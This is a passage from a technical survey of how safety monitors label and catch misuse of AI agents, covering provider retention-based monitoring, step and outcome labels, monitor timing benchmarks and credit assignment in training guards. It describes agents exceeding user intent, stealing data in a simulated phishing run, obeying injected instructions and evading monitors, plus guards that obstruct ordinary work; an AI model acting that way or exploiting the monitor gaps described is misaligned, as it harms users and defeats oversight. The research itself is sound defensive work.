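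That design could be a serious limitation for split-task misuse. A classifier is unlikely to refer requests that look harmless, so the monitor may see them only if they are in the sample. If the system sampled 10% of requests independently, it would keep all three pieces of a three-part project one time in a thousand. Sampling 10% of accounts instead would keep every piece for a tenth of users. How useful the method is against this kind of harm therefore depends on details such as the sampling rate and whether the system samples requests or accounts.

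OpenAI's developer documentation now cites an appendix to the technical white paper the company had promised for September. According to the same documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Anthropic's June rule was broader, applying retention to every business using the models.

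Anthropic softened its rule in September by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up monitoring across their requests, which it had called essential. The system entered public beta on November 23, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026).

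The system reports a suspected pattern in a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the customer's security team can retrieve the case and investigate. The case may concern an employee's misuse or an agent that has gone beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

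| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the monitor can compare | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older zero retention | Nowhere, with limited exceptions | Nothing beyond the current request | Usually nobody at the provider |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Requests from the past 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | A rolling window of requests | The customer's staff |
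| Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or encrypted at OpenAI | Related requests that the system has kept | The customer's staff |

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when a bank needs to investigate one of its employees or a stolen login. The bank knows who was using the account and what their job involves, so it can often resolve a false alarm more easily than the provider could. Alerting the customer makes much less sense if the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI's system allows for that case because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there."

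### The privacy objection

Monitoring people long enough to recognize a pattern means keeping a great deal of innocent material. In the example of a million users, 999,900 would have their activity stored and analyzed to find the other 100. The records may include medical details, legal advice or unpublished research, and a court or a thief could obtain them.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that keeping employees away from data is different from keeping the company's systems away from it. Software has to decrypt a conversation to analyze it, wherever the conversation is stored. The article, written before OpenAI's white paper was due, also criticizes both companies for not having disclosed their specific criteria for unsafe behavior or published an independent audit, so a customer couldn't tell which legitimate work might be flagged.

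According to the article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the June rule because of this objection. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

The article also describes a copyright suit in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data. Storing logs with the customer might offer less protection than zero retention, because neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain those logs.

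The companies reply that they can limit what happens to the data while still looking at activity over longer periods. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and that customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. OpenAI makes similar commitments about staff access and training for zero-retention customers, though the law requires it to keep and review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Neither company's newer system covers ordinary consumer accounts, so individual users get less protection from staff review than large businesses do.

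These replies address the worry about curious employees better than the worry about automated surveillance. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali describes a more technical response. Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software a distant machine is running. Together they could let customers verify that a monitor does only what the provider promised, instead of trusting the provider's policy. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges.

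Appeals are difficult because the same protections prevent the provider from checking its own verdicts. If OpenAI's system wrongly flags a security firm's routine work, OpenAI's staff see the alert's category and severity but not the work. The firm can correct the mistake by sharing the relevant conversations, but that discloses some of the material it wanted to keep private.

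## Labels on an agent's task and its outcome

Labels on messages, conversations and accounts are mostly judgments about text. An agent that uses tools can also do things like send a payment or delete a folder, and an outcome label records whether the effects were harmful. This label doesn't depend on how the request was worded, so erasing a shared drive gets the same label whether the user asked the agent to destroy the files or to tidy them up.

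Benchmarks differ in what they count as a harmful outcome. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard model for agents on four benchmarks, including AgentLAB and Agent-SafetyBench. AgentLAB counts an attack only if it achieves the attacker's objective, while Agent-SafetyBench also counts any unsafe action the agent executes before the guard steps in. An agent that deletes a folder and then restores it from a backup could therefore pass under AgentLAB's rule but fail under Agent-SafetyBench's.

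### What an outcome label misses

An outcome label can miss a harmful attempt that fails. If an agent tries to send money to a fraudster but mistypes the account number, no money moves and the outcome is safe. When Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav gave agents tasks divided into pieces, six of the seven agents neither refused nor fully completed the task in at least 15% of cases. An outcome label that required full completion would count those runs as safe, although the agents had been willing to attempt every piece.

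An agent can also have a low rate of harmful outcomes because it is incompetent. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Agent MechSuits* when they collected harmful runs from three small open models that operate a computer through its command line. The models often tried to do a complex job with a single command, then stopped, failed or refused before doing much damage.

Luo and colleagues built a defense that shifts a model's internal activity when it detects a harmful step. With this defense, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 17% of harmful steps, down from 74%. But 28% of the model's outputs collapsed into repetition or broke off mid-sentence, up from 2%. A program that checks only for damage can't distinguish these outputs from refusals.

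Scoring harmless tasks as well as attacks makes it easier to spot safety gains that come from obstructing ordinary work. AgentDojo, for example, measures both how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. When Xiong and colleagues changed one setting in the training of their guard, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks also fell, from 68% to 46%.

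Some harm appears only after the log ends. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up lighting software for a video game and is later asked to train a model on the same computer. The agent plans to install a newer graphics driver for the training, but that driver would break the lighting software. If the training then succeeds, the task would get the label "safe", and the damage would appear only when somebody reopened the game project.

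An outcome label also doesn't show how much difference the agent made, since the person might have done the same harm with a search engine. A human uplift trial measures that difference. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI model and others to work without it, then compare how many in each group complete a task, usually a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The model probably accounts for about ten of the 30 successes, but researchers can't tell which people needed it, so they can't convert this group result into labels on single sessions.

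### Source, failure and consequence

An "unsafe" label alone gives developers little idea of what to fix. *AgentDoG*, a guard from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, adds three labels to each unsafe trajectory: the source of the risk (such as a malicious user or an instruction hidden in a web page), the agent's failure (such as acting without confirmation), and the kind of harm (such as financial loss). Older schemes often put "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" in one list, though the first is a cause (planted instructions) and the second is a result, and one trajectory can easily involve both.

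The overall verdict follows the maximum rule, so one unsafe step makes the whole trajectory unsafe even if the agent then repairs the damage. Such a run might count as safe under an outcome label.

ATBench, the accompanying test set, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, with about nine turns each. It covers eight sources of risk, 14 types of failure and ten kinds of harm. Four language models labeled every trajectory, and they disagreed about the verdict in 227 cases. Two experts reviewed each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The experts accepted an "unsafe" verdict only if the record showed unsafe behavior and not just bad intent, and they removed verdicts that merely reflected limited capability. It is hard to separate limited capability from unsafe behavior here, because the categories include wasteful execution and opportunities lost through poor performance, and an agent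 that is bad at its job could fit both.

In the guard's training data, the labels came before the trajectories. A planning model received a source, a failure, a kind of harm and an intended verdict, and other models wrote a trajectory to match. Automated checks discarded about 48% of the results, some because they didn't fit their labels. This method covers rare risks well, but it favors trajectories with one clear cause and one clear consequence. ATBench comes from the same procedure with different tools, and allows one primary label per question. An agent that steals passwords and then uses them to take financial records causes several kinds of harm, so a labeler would have to pick one.

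None of the three labels marks the step at which the trajectory became unsafe.

### Three ways to label the steps

Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated run in which an agent steals a company's financial data for a user who asks for one thing at a time. The run has 72 messages, numbered from 0, and includes some unrelated harmless requests. The table applies three labeling rules to the run's main steps. The last two columns involve some judgment, and another labeler might label some steps differently.

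| What the agent does | Every step inherits the outcome | Only executing steps are harmful | Each prefix gets a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the company's staff portal (message 2) | Unsafe | No label | Safe |
| Drafts an email posing as the IT department (14) | Unsafe | No label | Potentially unsafe |
| Opens an email account to send it from (22) | Unsafe | No label | Potentially unsafe |
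| Sends the email to employees (32) | Unsafe | Harmful | Unsafe |
| Saves the passwords from their replies (44) | Unsafe | Harmful | Unsafe |
| Logs in to the portal as an employee (51) | Unsafe | Harmful | Unsafe |
| Emails the financial data to an outsider (68) | Unsafe | Harmful | Unsafe |
| Reports that the work is finished (71) | Unsafe | No label | Unsafe |

If every step takes the label of the outcome, even the agent's help with the unrelated requests is labeled unsafe. Luo and colleagues reject this rule because it doesn't distinguish a malicious task from a harmful action, which makes a detector less useful for deciding when to intervene. They label only the steps that directly carry out an attack as harmful. They don't want to label preparatory steps harmless, since those contribute to the attack, so they leave them out of their detector's training data.

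The detector is a linear probe, like the one Anthropic applies to Claude's internal activity. Steps in which an agent carries out a malicious task are labeled harmful, while refusals and all steps from benign tasks are labeled harmless, including some that resemble the commands used in attacks. The full dataset has 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks. On tasks held out from training, the probe classified 95.4% to 99.2% of steps correctly, depending on the agent.

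Luo and colleagues also tested whether the probe could anticipate harm by applying it to the step just before each harmful one. It flagged 92.3% of these steps for one agent and 96.8% for another. These percentages match 12 of 13 steps and 30 of 31, so the samples were tiny. Every step in the test counted as a positive, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Luo and colleagues call the result preliminary.

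The probe may have learned to recognize malicious tasks that the agent hasn't refused, rather than harmful steps. It could do well this way because all its harmful examples came from malicious tasks, and the agent's internal activity at each step can reflect the task's instructions. This would explain the high scores on preparatory steps. It would also explain why the probe did not reliably detect the danger in another test, where the user's task was benign and the malicious instruction came from material the agent read.

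Xiong and colleagues label prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is "safe" if the task can proceed without harm, "unsafe" if it contains enough evidence that harm will follow, and "potentially unsafe" if there is a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. Of their 75,180 examples, 34,100 are safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

The middle label, "potentially unsafe", suits the draft email in the table because a company might send a fake phishing message to train its own staff. When Xiong and colleagues used their guard, only an "unsafe" verdict stopped the agent. The potentially unsafe examples therefore teach the guard to recognize a risk without yet stopping the agent.

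### Labels that depend on the future

GPT-5.5 labeled the prefixes for Xiong and colleagues and also summarized what happened after each one. It therefore had access to the continuation, while the trained guard receives only the prefix. Xiong and colleagues don't specify how far the continuation influenced the labels, and their definitions leave this unclear. The definition for the training data concerns the evidence in the prefix, but the guard's instructions define "unsafe" to mean that harm will follow.

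Whether a label describes the task or the outcome matters when the same opening leads to different endings. Suppose 100 runs begin with an identical draft notice from an IT department, and in ten of them the agent later steals passwords. Labels based on the ending would mark those ten openings unsafe. If a monitor lets all 100 runs continue, a test based on those labels will record ten misses, even though the ten openings are identical to the other 90.

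Xiong and colleagues try to make use of hindsight by training the guard to predict what comes next. The guard first writes a short forecast, $S$, of what the agent will do. It then reads the prefix and the forecast together and gives a verdict. In training, the forecast earns the reward

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S,s) + \lambda u.$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}(S,s)$ measures how well the forecast $S$ matches $s$, the summary of what happened, and $u$ is the average reward of the verdicts based on that forecast. A verdict's reward depends mostly on whether it matches the label. The weight $\lambda$ was normally 0.5, and raising it to 0.75 produced the obstructive guard described earlier.

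Averaged over three benchmarks, 12.3% of attacks succeeded when the guard had no forecast, 7.2% when it used its own forecasts, and 5.2% when it was given a summary of what actually happened next. Perfect foresight would therefore have lowered the rate by only two more points, and part of that difference could be chance because Xiong and colleagues evaluated each version once.

Foresight helped much less when the guard was given only the beginning of a run. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time when the guard had the first quarter of the run and 17.5% when it had the first half. The effect was largest on LPS-Bench, which tests for harm caused by poor long-range planning. Attacks on that benchmark succeeded 49.8% of the time with the first quarter and 7.5% with the full run. Much of the evidence the guard needed evidently came late in the run.

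### When a flag comes in time

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 simulated transcripts to test when monitors raise their first flag. For each harmful run they define a harm window,

$$W = [E,\, O_{\text{exec}}].$$

The window opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. It closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, when the agent executes the overall goal. This is the first tool call at or after the message in which the agent commits to that goal, or that message itself if there is no such call.

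In the phishing run, the window opens at message 25, where the agent sets out to send the email to employees, and closes at message 68, where the agent sends the financial data to the outsider. A first flag at any message from 25 to 68 gets full credit. A first flag at message 14 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

Giving equal credit to every flag within the window overrates slow monitors. A flag at message 60 could still prevent the theft of the financial data, but by then the agent has already collected the passwords and broken into the portal. In a run with several harms, each harm has its own last point at which a flag could prevent it, and the window marks only the latest of these points.

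The benchmark covers split tasks, based on the DecomposedHarm sequences, and prompt injections, based on AgentDojo. The harmless injection runs also contain the planted instruction, but the agent ignores it. The median window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for injections. The table shows four monitors, all using Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: harmful runs flagged | Split tasks: first flag in window | Injections: AUC | Injections: first flag in window |
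|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
| The intent of everything so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, given the history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the intent of everything so far had the highest AUC on split tasks but the worst timing. On injections it did little better than guessing, because its input contained the malicious instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. Judging the agent's action instead solved that problem. Llama Guard 4, an ordinary guard model, also did worse on injections, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.91 on split tasks. Its categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that obeys an instruction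 its user never gave.

On split tasks, most of the gap between 16.6% and 43.3% comes from flags that were one message early. The intent monitor also scores the user's messages, so it often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, 41.0% of its first flags fell in the window. In practice, a warning one message earlier would have been at least as useful.

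The other misplaced flags were nearly all early too. For each monitor examined, flags came late in at most 3% of harmful runs. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or profiling a private person. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window had opened too late, and one had no good reason.

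The low timing scores therefore mostly reflect a labeling rule that doesn't count preparation as harm. Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what it triggers. A human reviewer would probably want to know about a phishing draft, but an automatic block at that point would also stop a security team from writing a training exercise.

The timing scores are also inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold on the test runs to maximize the number of first flags in the window. When they set thresholds in advance on separate harmless runs, the share fell to 37.8% for the quotation monitor, 21.4% for the action monitor and 3.8% for the intent monitor. A different model, Qwen3.6, reached 53.8% with its best monitor, but 32.1% when that monitor's threshold was set in advance.

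A 10% false-positive rate would also be far too high for most services. At 2%, the first three monitors in the table had a usable threshold in only one of their six tests.

### Runs in which the agent refuses

Early flags matter more if the agent is about to refuse. To test this, Pramod and colleagues made three versions of each of 548 harmful runs, copying the run up to a chosen point and replacing the rest with a refusal. In the version with the earliest refusal, the agent refuses where it would have taken its first harmful step, so it never does anything the benchmark counts as harmful.

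On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these early refusals, though their thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs. They flagged the preparation before the refusal, which the refused run shares with the harmful one, and almost never flagged the refusal message itself.

The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the early refusals on the models where it had a usable threshold. It usually rated the refusal message itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10 for maliciousness. When an agent declines because a series of requests looks like fraud, its refusal signals that suspicion to the monitor.

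Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That is right if the label describes the agent's conduct, and each flag takes a reviewer's time when there is no harmful action left to stop. But the user pursued a harmful goal, so the same flag could be correct as a label on the user. The stalking case also combined a safe refusal with an unsafe user.

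The exact percentages are less certain because the refusals were placed using an older set of labels. In the newer labels, the harm starts at a different message in 294 of the 548 runs, usually a later one, and another 42 runs contain no harmful action.

### What simulated runs can show

Gemma 4 was given the user's overall goal when it generated the split-task runs, so the runs could contain clues that a monitor wouldn't find in real logs. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful runs without giving Gemma the goal. The intent monitor flagged 40 of the new runs and 42 of the originals, so it probably wasn't relying on clues that came from Gemma having the goal. The check can't rule out other clues, such as tool results that look different when a model makes them up for a harmful task.

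Claude Opus 5, a language model, also labeled where the harm began in the split tasks. In 105 of the 1,164 runs built to be harmful, it labeled no action as harmful in itself. Pramod and colleagues left these runs out of the timing scores, so the benchmark can't show when a monitor should step in if the harm comes only from the combination of actions.

The transcripts are also fixed, so they can't show what happens when a person adapts to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitoring. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials. In those attacks, the agent was the adversary and chose its actions to avoid detection. Such attacks are harder to catch than a task that a user splits up and an unsuspecting agent carries out.

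The training data for *AgentDoG* and for Xiong and colleagues' guard also rely on invented tool results. Luo and colleagues instead ran every command in an isolated container, so their agents' actions had real effects there. The drawback was a shortage of long harmful runs, because the small models they used rarely got that far.

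## How one label is shared out among many decisions

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to do the same again. If the score covers a whole conversation or agent run, the training method has to share it out among dozens of decisions. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Multiple-instance learning also works back from a group's label to its members, but it usually starts from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so misplaced credit changes the responses it later produces and learns from.

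The usual measure of credit is the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than the alternatives. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

### The same advantage for every step

A common way to compute the advantage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ receives a single reward, $R_i$. As Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, GRPO then compares each reward with those of the whole group:

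$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Let $x$ be the task, $y_i$ the text the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability the model gives to each token. Without the terms that limit the size of each update, training moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

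The inner sum runs over every token in the attempt, and $A_i$ is outside that sum. Every token, and so every decision, gets the same advantage.

Suppose a monitor reviews a recorded agent run with six steps. The first five are harmless, and in the sixth the agent sends a confidential file to an outsider. Before each step, the monitor either lets the agent continue or stops it. Developers replay the run four times, and the monitor's answers vary because it samples its words at random. It correctly allows the first five steps in every replay. At the sixth, it stops the agent three times and lets it send the file once.

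The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each successful replay gets an advantage of $0.25/0.433 \approx +0.58$, and the failed one gets $-0.75/0.433 \approx -1.73$. Training therefore discourages all six decisions in the failed replay, though five were right.

The damage is smaller than it looks, because the other three replays encourage the same five decisions by 0.58 each, and their total of about 1.73 matches the failed replay's penalty. If the monitor had written the same words at step one in all four replays, the effects would cancel. In practice its explanations differ, so training discourages whatever wording happened to come up in the failed replay. This is mostly noise, which slows learning. A systematic error can arise if the monitor nearly always misses step six, because letting the agent continue at step one then almost always ends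 in failure and earns hardly more credit than stopping it too early.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a run's credit into three parts. Let $V$ be the expected reward just before a decision and $Q$ the expected reward just after it. Then

$$R-\mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{(V-\mathbb{E}[R])}_{\text{earlier events}} + \underbrace{(Q-V)}_{\text{this decision}} + \underbrace{(R-Q)}_{\text{later events}}.$$

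If the monitor's true chance of success is 0.75, the failed replay breaks down as follows:

| Decision in the failed replay | Earlier events | This decision | Later events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at step one | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Continue at step six | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

GRPO uses only the total, so it doesn't distinguish the harmless decision from the mistake. In longer runs, events before or after a decision can outweigh the decision's own effect, and training may then discourage a good action or encourage a bad one.

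### Comparing decisions made at the same point

One solution is to compare a decision only with other decisions made at the same prefix. Suppose each correct decision scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If $n$ responses share a prefix and $\sigma_i$ is the score of response $i$, its advantage can be its own score minus the average of the others:

$$A_i = \sigma_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\sigma_k.$$

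At step six, continuing gets an advantage of $-1 - 1 = -2$, and each stop gets $1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(1+1-1) = +\tfrac{2}{3}$. At each of the first five steps, all four replays scored +1, so every advantage is zero and those decisions are not adjusted.

This method needs a score for each step and several responses to the same history. The second requirement is easy to meet for a monitor, because the recorded agent does the same thing next whenever the monitor lets it continue. It can be very hard to meet for an agent, because two attempts at the same task may diverge after the first action and then have no later situation in common.

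Wei and colleagues dealt with this by sampling $G$ actions from each situation the agent reaches. Over $K$ turns, that takes $G^{K-1}$ runs, or 32,768 for eight actions and six turns. They tested the method on a task with only two turns, a web-style search followed by an answer, where it needs no more runs than GRPO. The agent gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% when GRPO added the same intermediate rewards into one score for the run. Since both versions received the same kinds of reward, most of the gain probably came from how the method assigned credit. A third agent, rewarded only for its final answer, ended up with no successful searches and no correct answers.

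*RTPO* needs far fewer runs. It takes one complete run and branches off from each turn, working backward from the last. Seven branches at each of six turns make 42 extra runs. The method improves later decisions before it scores earlier ones, so a good opening is less likely to get a bad score because of a mistake near the end. Li and colleagues report gains of 21.5% over methods that credit whole runs and 10.8% over other turn-level methods.

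### StepSafe's timing scores

The right response from a monitor changes as harm approaches, so scoring its responses only as correct or incorrect is crude. Gu and colleagues designed StepSafe to learn when each response is appropriate. Before each action, the monitor reads the task, the agent's permissions, the history and the proposed action. It then lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops the agent.

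Each unsafe run in the training data has three labelled steps. The signal, $s$, is the first step at which the risk is visible. The boundary, $b$, is the step that breaks the rules. The last preventable step, $h$, is the last point at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent with permission to read only sales figures searches for salary records, downloads them and emails them to an outsider. The search is the signal, the download is the boundary and the email is the last preventable step.

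| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still some steps away | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training ignores steps after $h$. During the salary search, the agent gets more reward for asking a question than for stopping, since the user may have a good reason. By the time of the email, it gets reward only for stopping. The harm window, by contrast, opens only when the agent commits to something harmful, so a question about the search might count as too early under that approach.

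StepSafe compares responses at the same prefix, using the formula above. It gives half of the training weight to steps that call for intervention, because routine steps would otherwise dominate. When Gu and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate the correct answer at all 22,000 annotated steps, the model failed to intervene in time in 67% of unsafe runs. About 85% of those correct answers were "continue".

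To compare ways of sharing credit, they trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of four methods and tested each version on five benchmarks of agent runs. Their score was Youden's J, which is the share of unsafe runs flagged plus the share of safe runs left unflagged, minus 100 percentage points. A monitor that flags at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The first column below is calculated from the other two.

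| How the method gives credit | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs left unflagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | 66.2% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| A score for each step, normalized over the task | 60.5% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| GiGPO | 59.1% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| A score for each step, compared at the same prefix | 71.1% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Giving each step its own reward did not help by itself. The worst method did this but compared each decision with every other decision in the task. The four-replay example has 24 decisions, 23 of them correct. When their rewards are normalized together, each correct decision gets +0.21 and the miss gets −4.80. Each of the three correct stops gets the same credit as each of the 20 routine decisions to continue, so the routine decisions together receive 87% of the positive credit.

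GiGPO, an existing method, compares decisions made in the same situation but scores each one by the rewards that follow it. This brings back the original problem, in which a correct decision at step one loses credit because of a miss at step six.

The advantage of same-prefix credit over whole-run credit is less certain. Gu and colleagues measured variation between training runs only for their finished monitor, whose J had a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs. If the versions in the table vary as much, a gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance, while a gap of 4.8 probably isn't. The same-prefix version also flagged more runs of both kinds, so part of the difference was a shift toward caution. And it was the only version that gave extra weight to intervention steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison.

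The timing scores hardly affected J. A version with the same comparison and weighting but a plain right-or-wrong reward reached a J of 41.0. However, the monitor first stopped exactly at the boundary in 30.7% of unsafe runs with the timing scores, compared with 26.5% without them.

Training on good examples mattered more than any of these choices. Imitating about 2,400 selected steps, without reinforcement learning, gave a J of 46.2, higher than all four versions in the table. Adding same-prefix credit afterward raised J to 51.9.

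Same-prefix credit provides no training signal when every response at a prefix gets the same score, because all the advantages are zero, even if every response is wrong. When Gu and colleagues sampled eight responses at each of 4,111 prefixes, all eight were right at 55% of them and all eight were wrong at 5%. To train the monitor at those prefixes, they had a second copy of the model read the annotations and guide the first copy's wording. On safe steps, the second copy also received rules that the monitor had written about its own past false alarms. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms it came from and none of the similar real violations.

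This addition raised J only to 53.0, but it helped the monitor distinguish similar runs. The monitor judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of 327 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe run of the same task, up from 68.2%. Same-prefix credit alone had made it flag both runs more often.

### Monitors trained on whole runs

The most striking failures in Gu and colleagues' tests came from two monitors trained on verdicts on complete runs. AgentDoG left only 41.3% of safe runs unflagged, and ShieldAgent, a scorer released with Agent-SafetyBench, left 34.7%. Both missed very little harm, but a service that used them this way would interrupt most of its safe runs.

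The test is partly responsible. AgentDoG judged each run again before every action, and one alarm counted as flagging the whole run. If a safe run has six steps and errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 14% of prefixes will leave about 40% of safe runs unflagged.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes the same accumulation of false alarms in monitors that look for errors in a model's written reasoning. When a monitor had to judge every step and one alarm was enough to flag the whole chain of reasoning, the share of sound reasoning left unflagged ranged from 17.8% for the weakest monitor to 96.7% for Claude Fable 5. Repeated judgments therefore produce many false alarms with weak monitors but don't have to with strong ones.

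Accumulation can't explain all of the results, because the same rule applied to every monitor in Gu and colleagues' comparison. The untrained Qwen3-4B left 64.1% of safe runs unflagged, and *StepGuard* (2026), which was trained on labels for individual steps, left 78.5%. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent must also have been worse at judging a partial run, or more likely to call one unsafe. When AgentDoG reads whole runs from R-Judge, a public benchmark, it classifies about 92% of them correctly. Its average F1 for safe and unsafe runs on the same benchmark was only 53.4 in the step-by-step test.

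A monitor trained on complete runs has always been shown the ending, and some monitors probably treat an unfinished risky task as a harmful one, but they can also make the opposite error. *HINTBench* (2026) tested models on 800 partial runs, half of them cut off just after the first risky action. The best model's average F1 was 64.4, compared with 80.3 on complete runs, and it strongly favored "safe" verdicts. Each case also required only one verdict, so false alarms could not accumulate.

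Using these monitors step by step therefore probably explains most of their false alarms, partly because they check each run many times and partly because they had not learned to judge unfinished runs. Some false alarms would remain even without step-by-step use. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from several mainstream monitors were for safe runs, though that share also depends on how many safe runs the test contains.

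A benchmark that matches the intended use would reveal the problem sooner. *ATBench* (2026), for example, tests judgments of completed runs. When Gu and colleagues ran AgentDoG and ShieldAgent on it step by step, neither did better than chance.

Developers can also train on partial text. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that checks responses sentence by sentence, is trained first on full conversations and then on prefixes. For unsafe responses, most training prefixes end near the point where the danger first shows. *StepGuard*'s results suggest that one model can classify both complete runs and individual steps. Averaged over several benchmarks, it classified 83.0% of runs and 84.8% of steps correctly.

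### Preferences between whole conversations

Chatbots usually learn from comparisons between two replies to the same message. That works badly when the value of a reply depends on what comes next. An assistant that asks why someone wants to mix two cleaning products may seem less helpful than one that answers at once, and a rater who sees only the two replies can't know whether the question helped.

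In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had a judge compare complete conversations instead. They trained small language models to play a teacher whose student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, took the place of human raters and chose the better of two conversations.

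A preference between whole conversations can still give different replies different amounts of credit. The method also trains a second model to estimate, at each point in a conversation, how likely the final result is to be preferred. A reply gets credit if that estimate rises by more than expected.

Shani and colleagues tested the effect of the label's unit by training models to play a teacher. The general method was the same, but some models learned from preferences between single replies and others from preferences between whole conversations. Gemini Ultra, used as the judge, rated the conversation-trained teacher better in 55% of comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters and in 82% when they had three billion. A new algorithm that learned directly from conversation preferences did even better, but that gain reflects the algorithm as well as the unit.

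Shani and colleagues also continued the conversation from both replies in each pair and had the judge compare the complete conversations. A teacher trained on the resulting labels did no better than one trained on ordinary reply labels, and a different judge preferred the conversation-trained teacher to the one trained on these new labels 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they reflect how a conversation would go under the teacher's old behavior, which training changes.

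These results come from small models, a simulated student and preferences supplied by another model, and none concerns safety. Researchers have since extended the approach. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several conversation-level versions of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

A preference between whole conversations can give credit to a dangerous reply. This happens when judges prefer a warm, useful conversation with one dangerous reply to a dull conversation with none. A good estimate of each turn's value might correct this after many examples, but only if judges usually mark conversations down for such replies. A separate safety label avoids weighing safety against warmth and usefulness.

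### One safety bit per run

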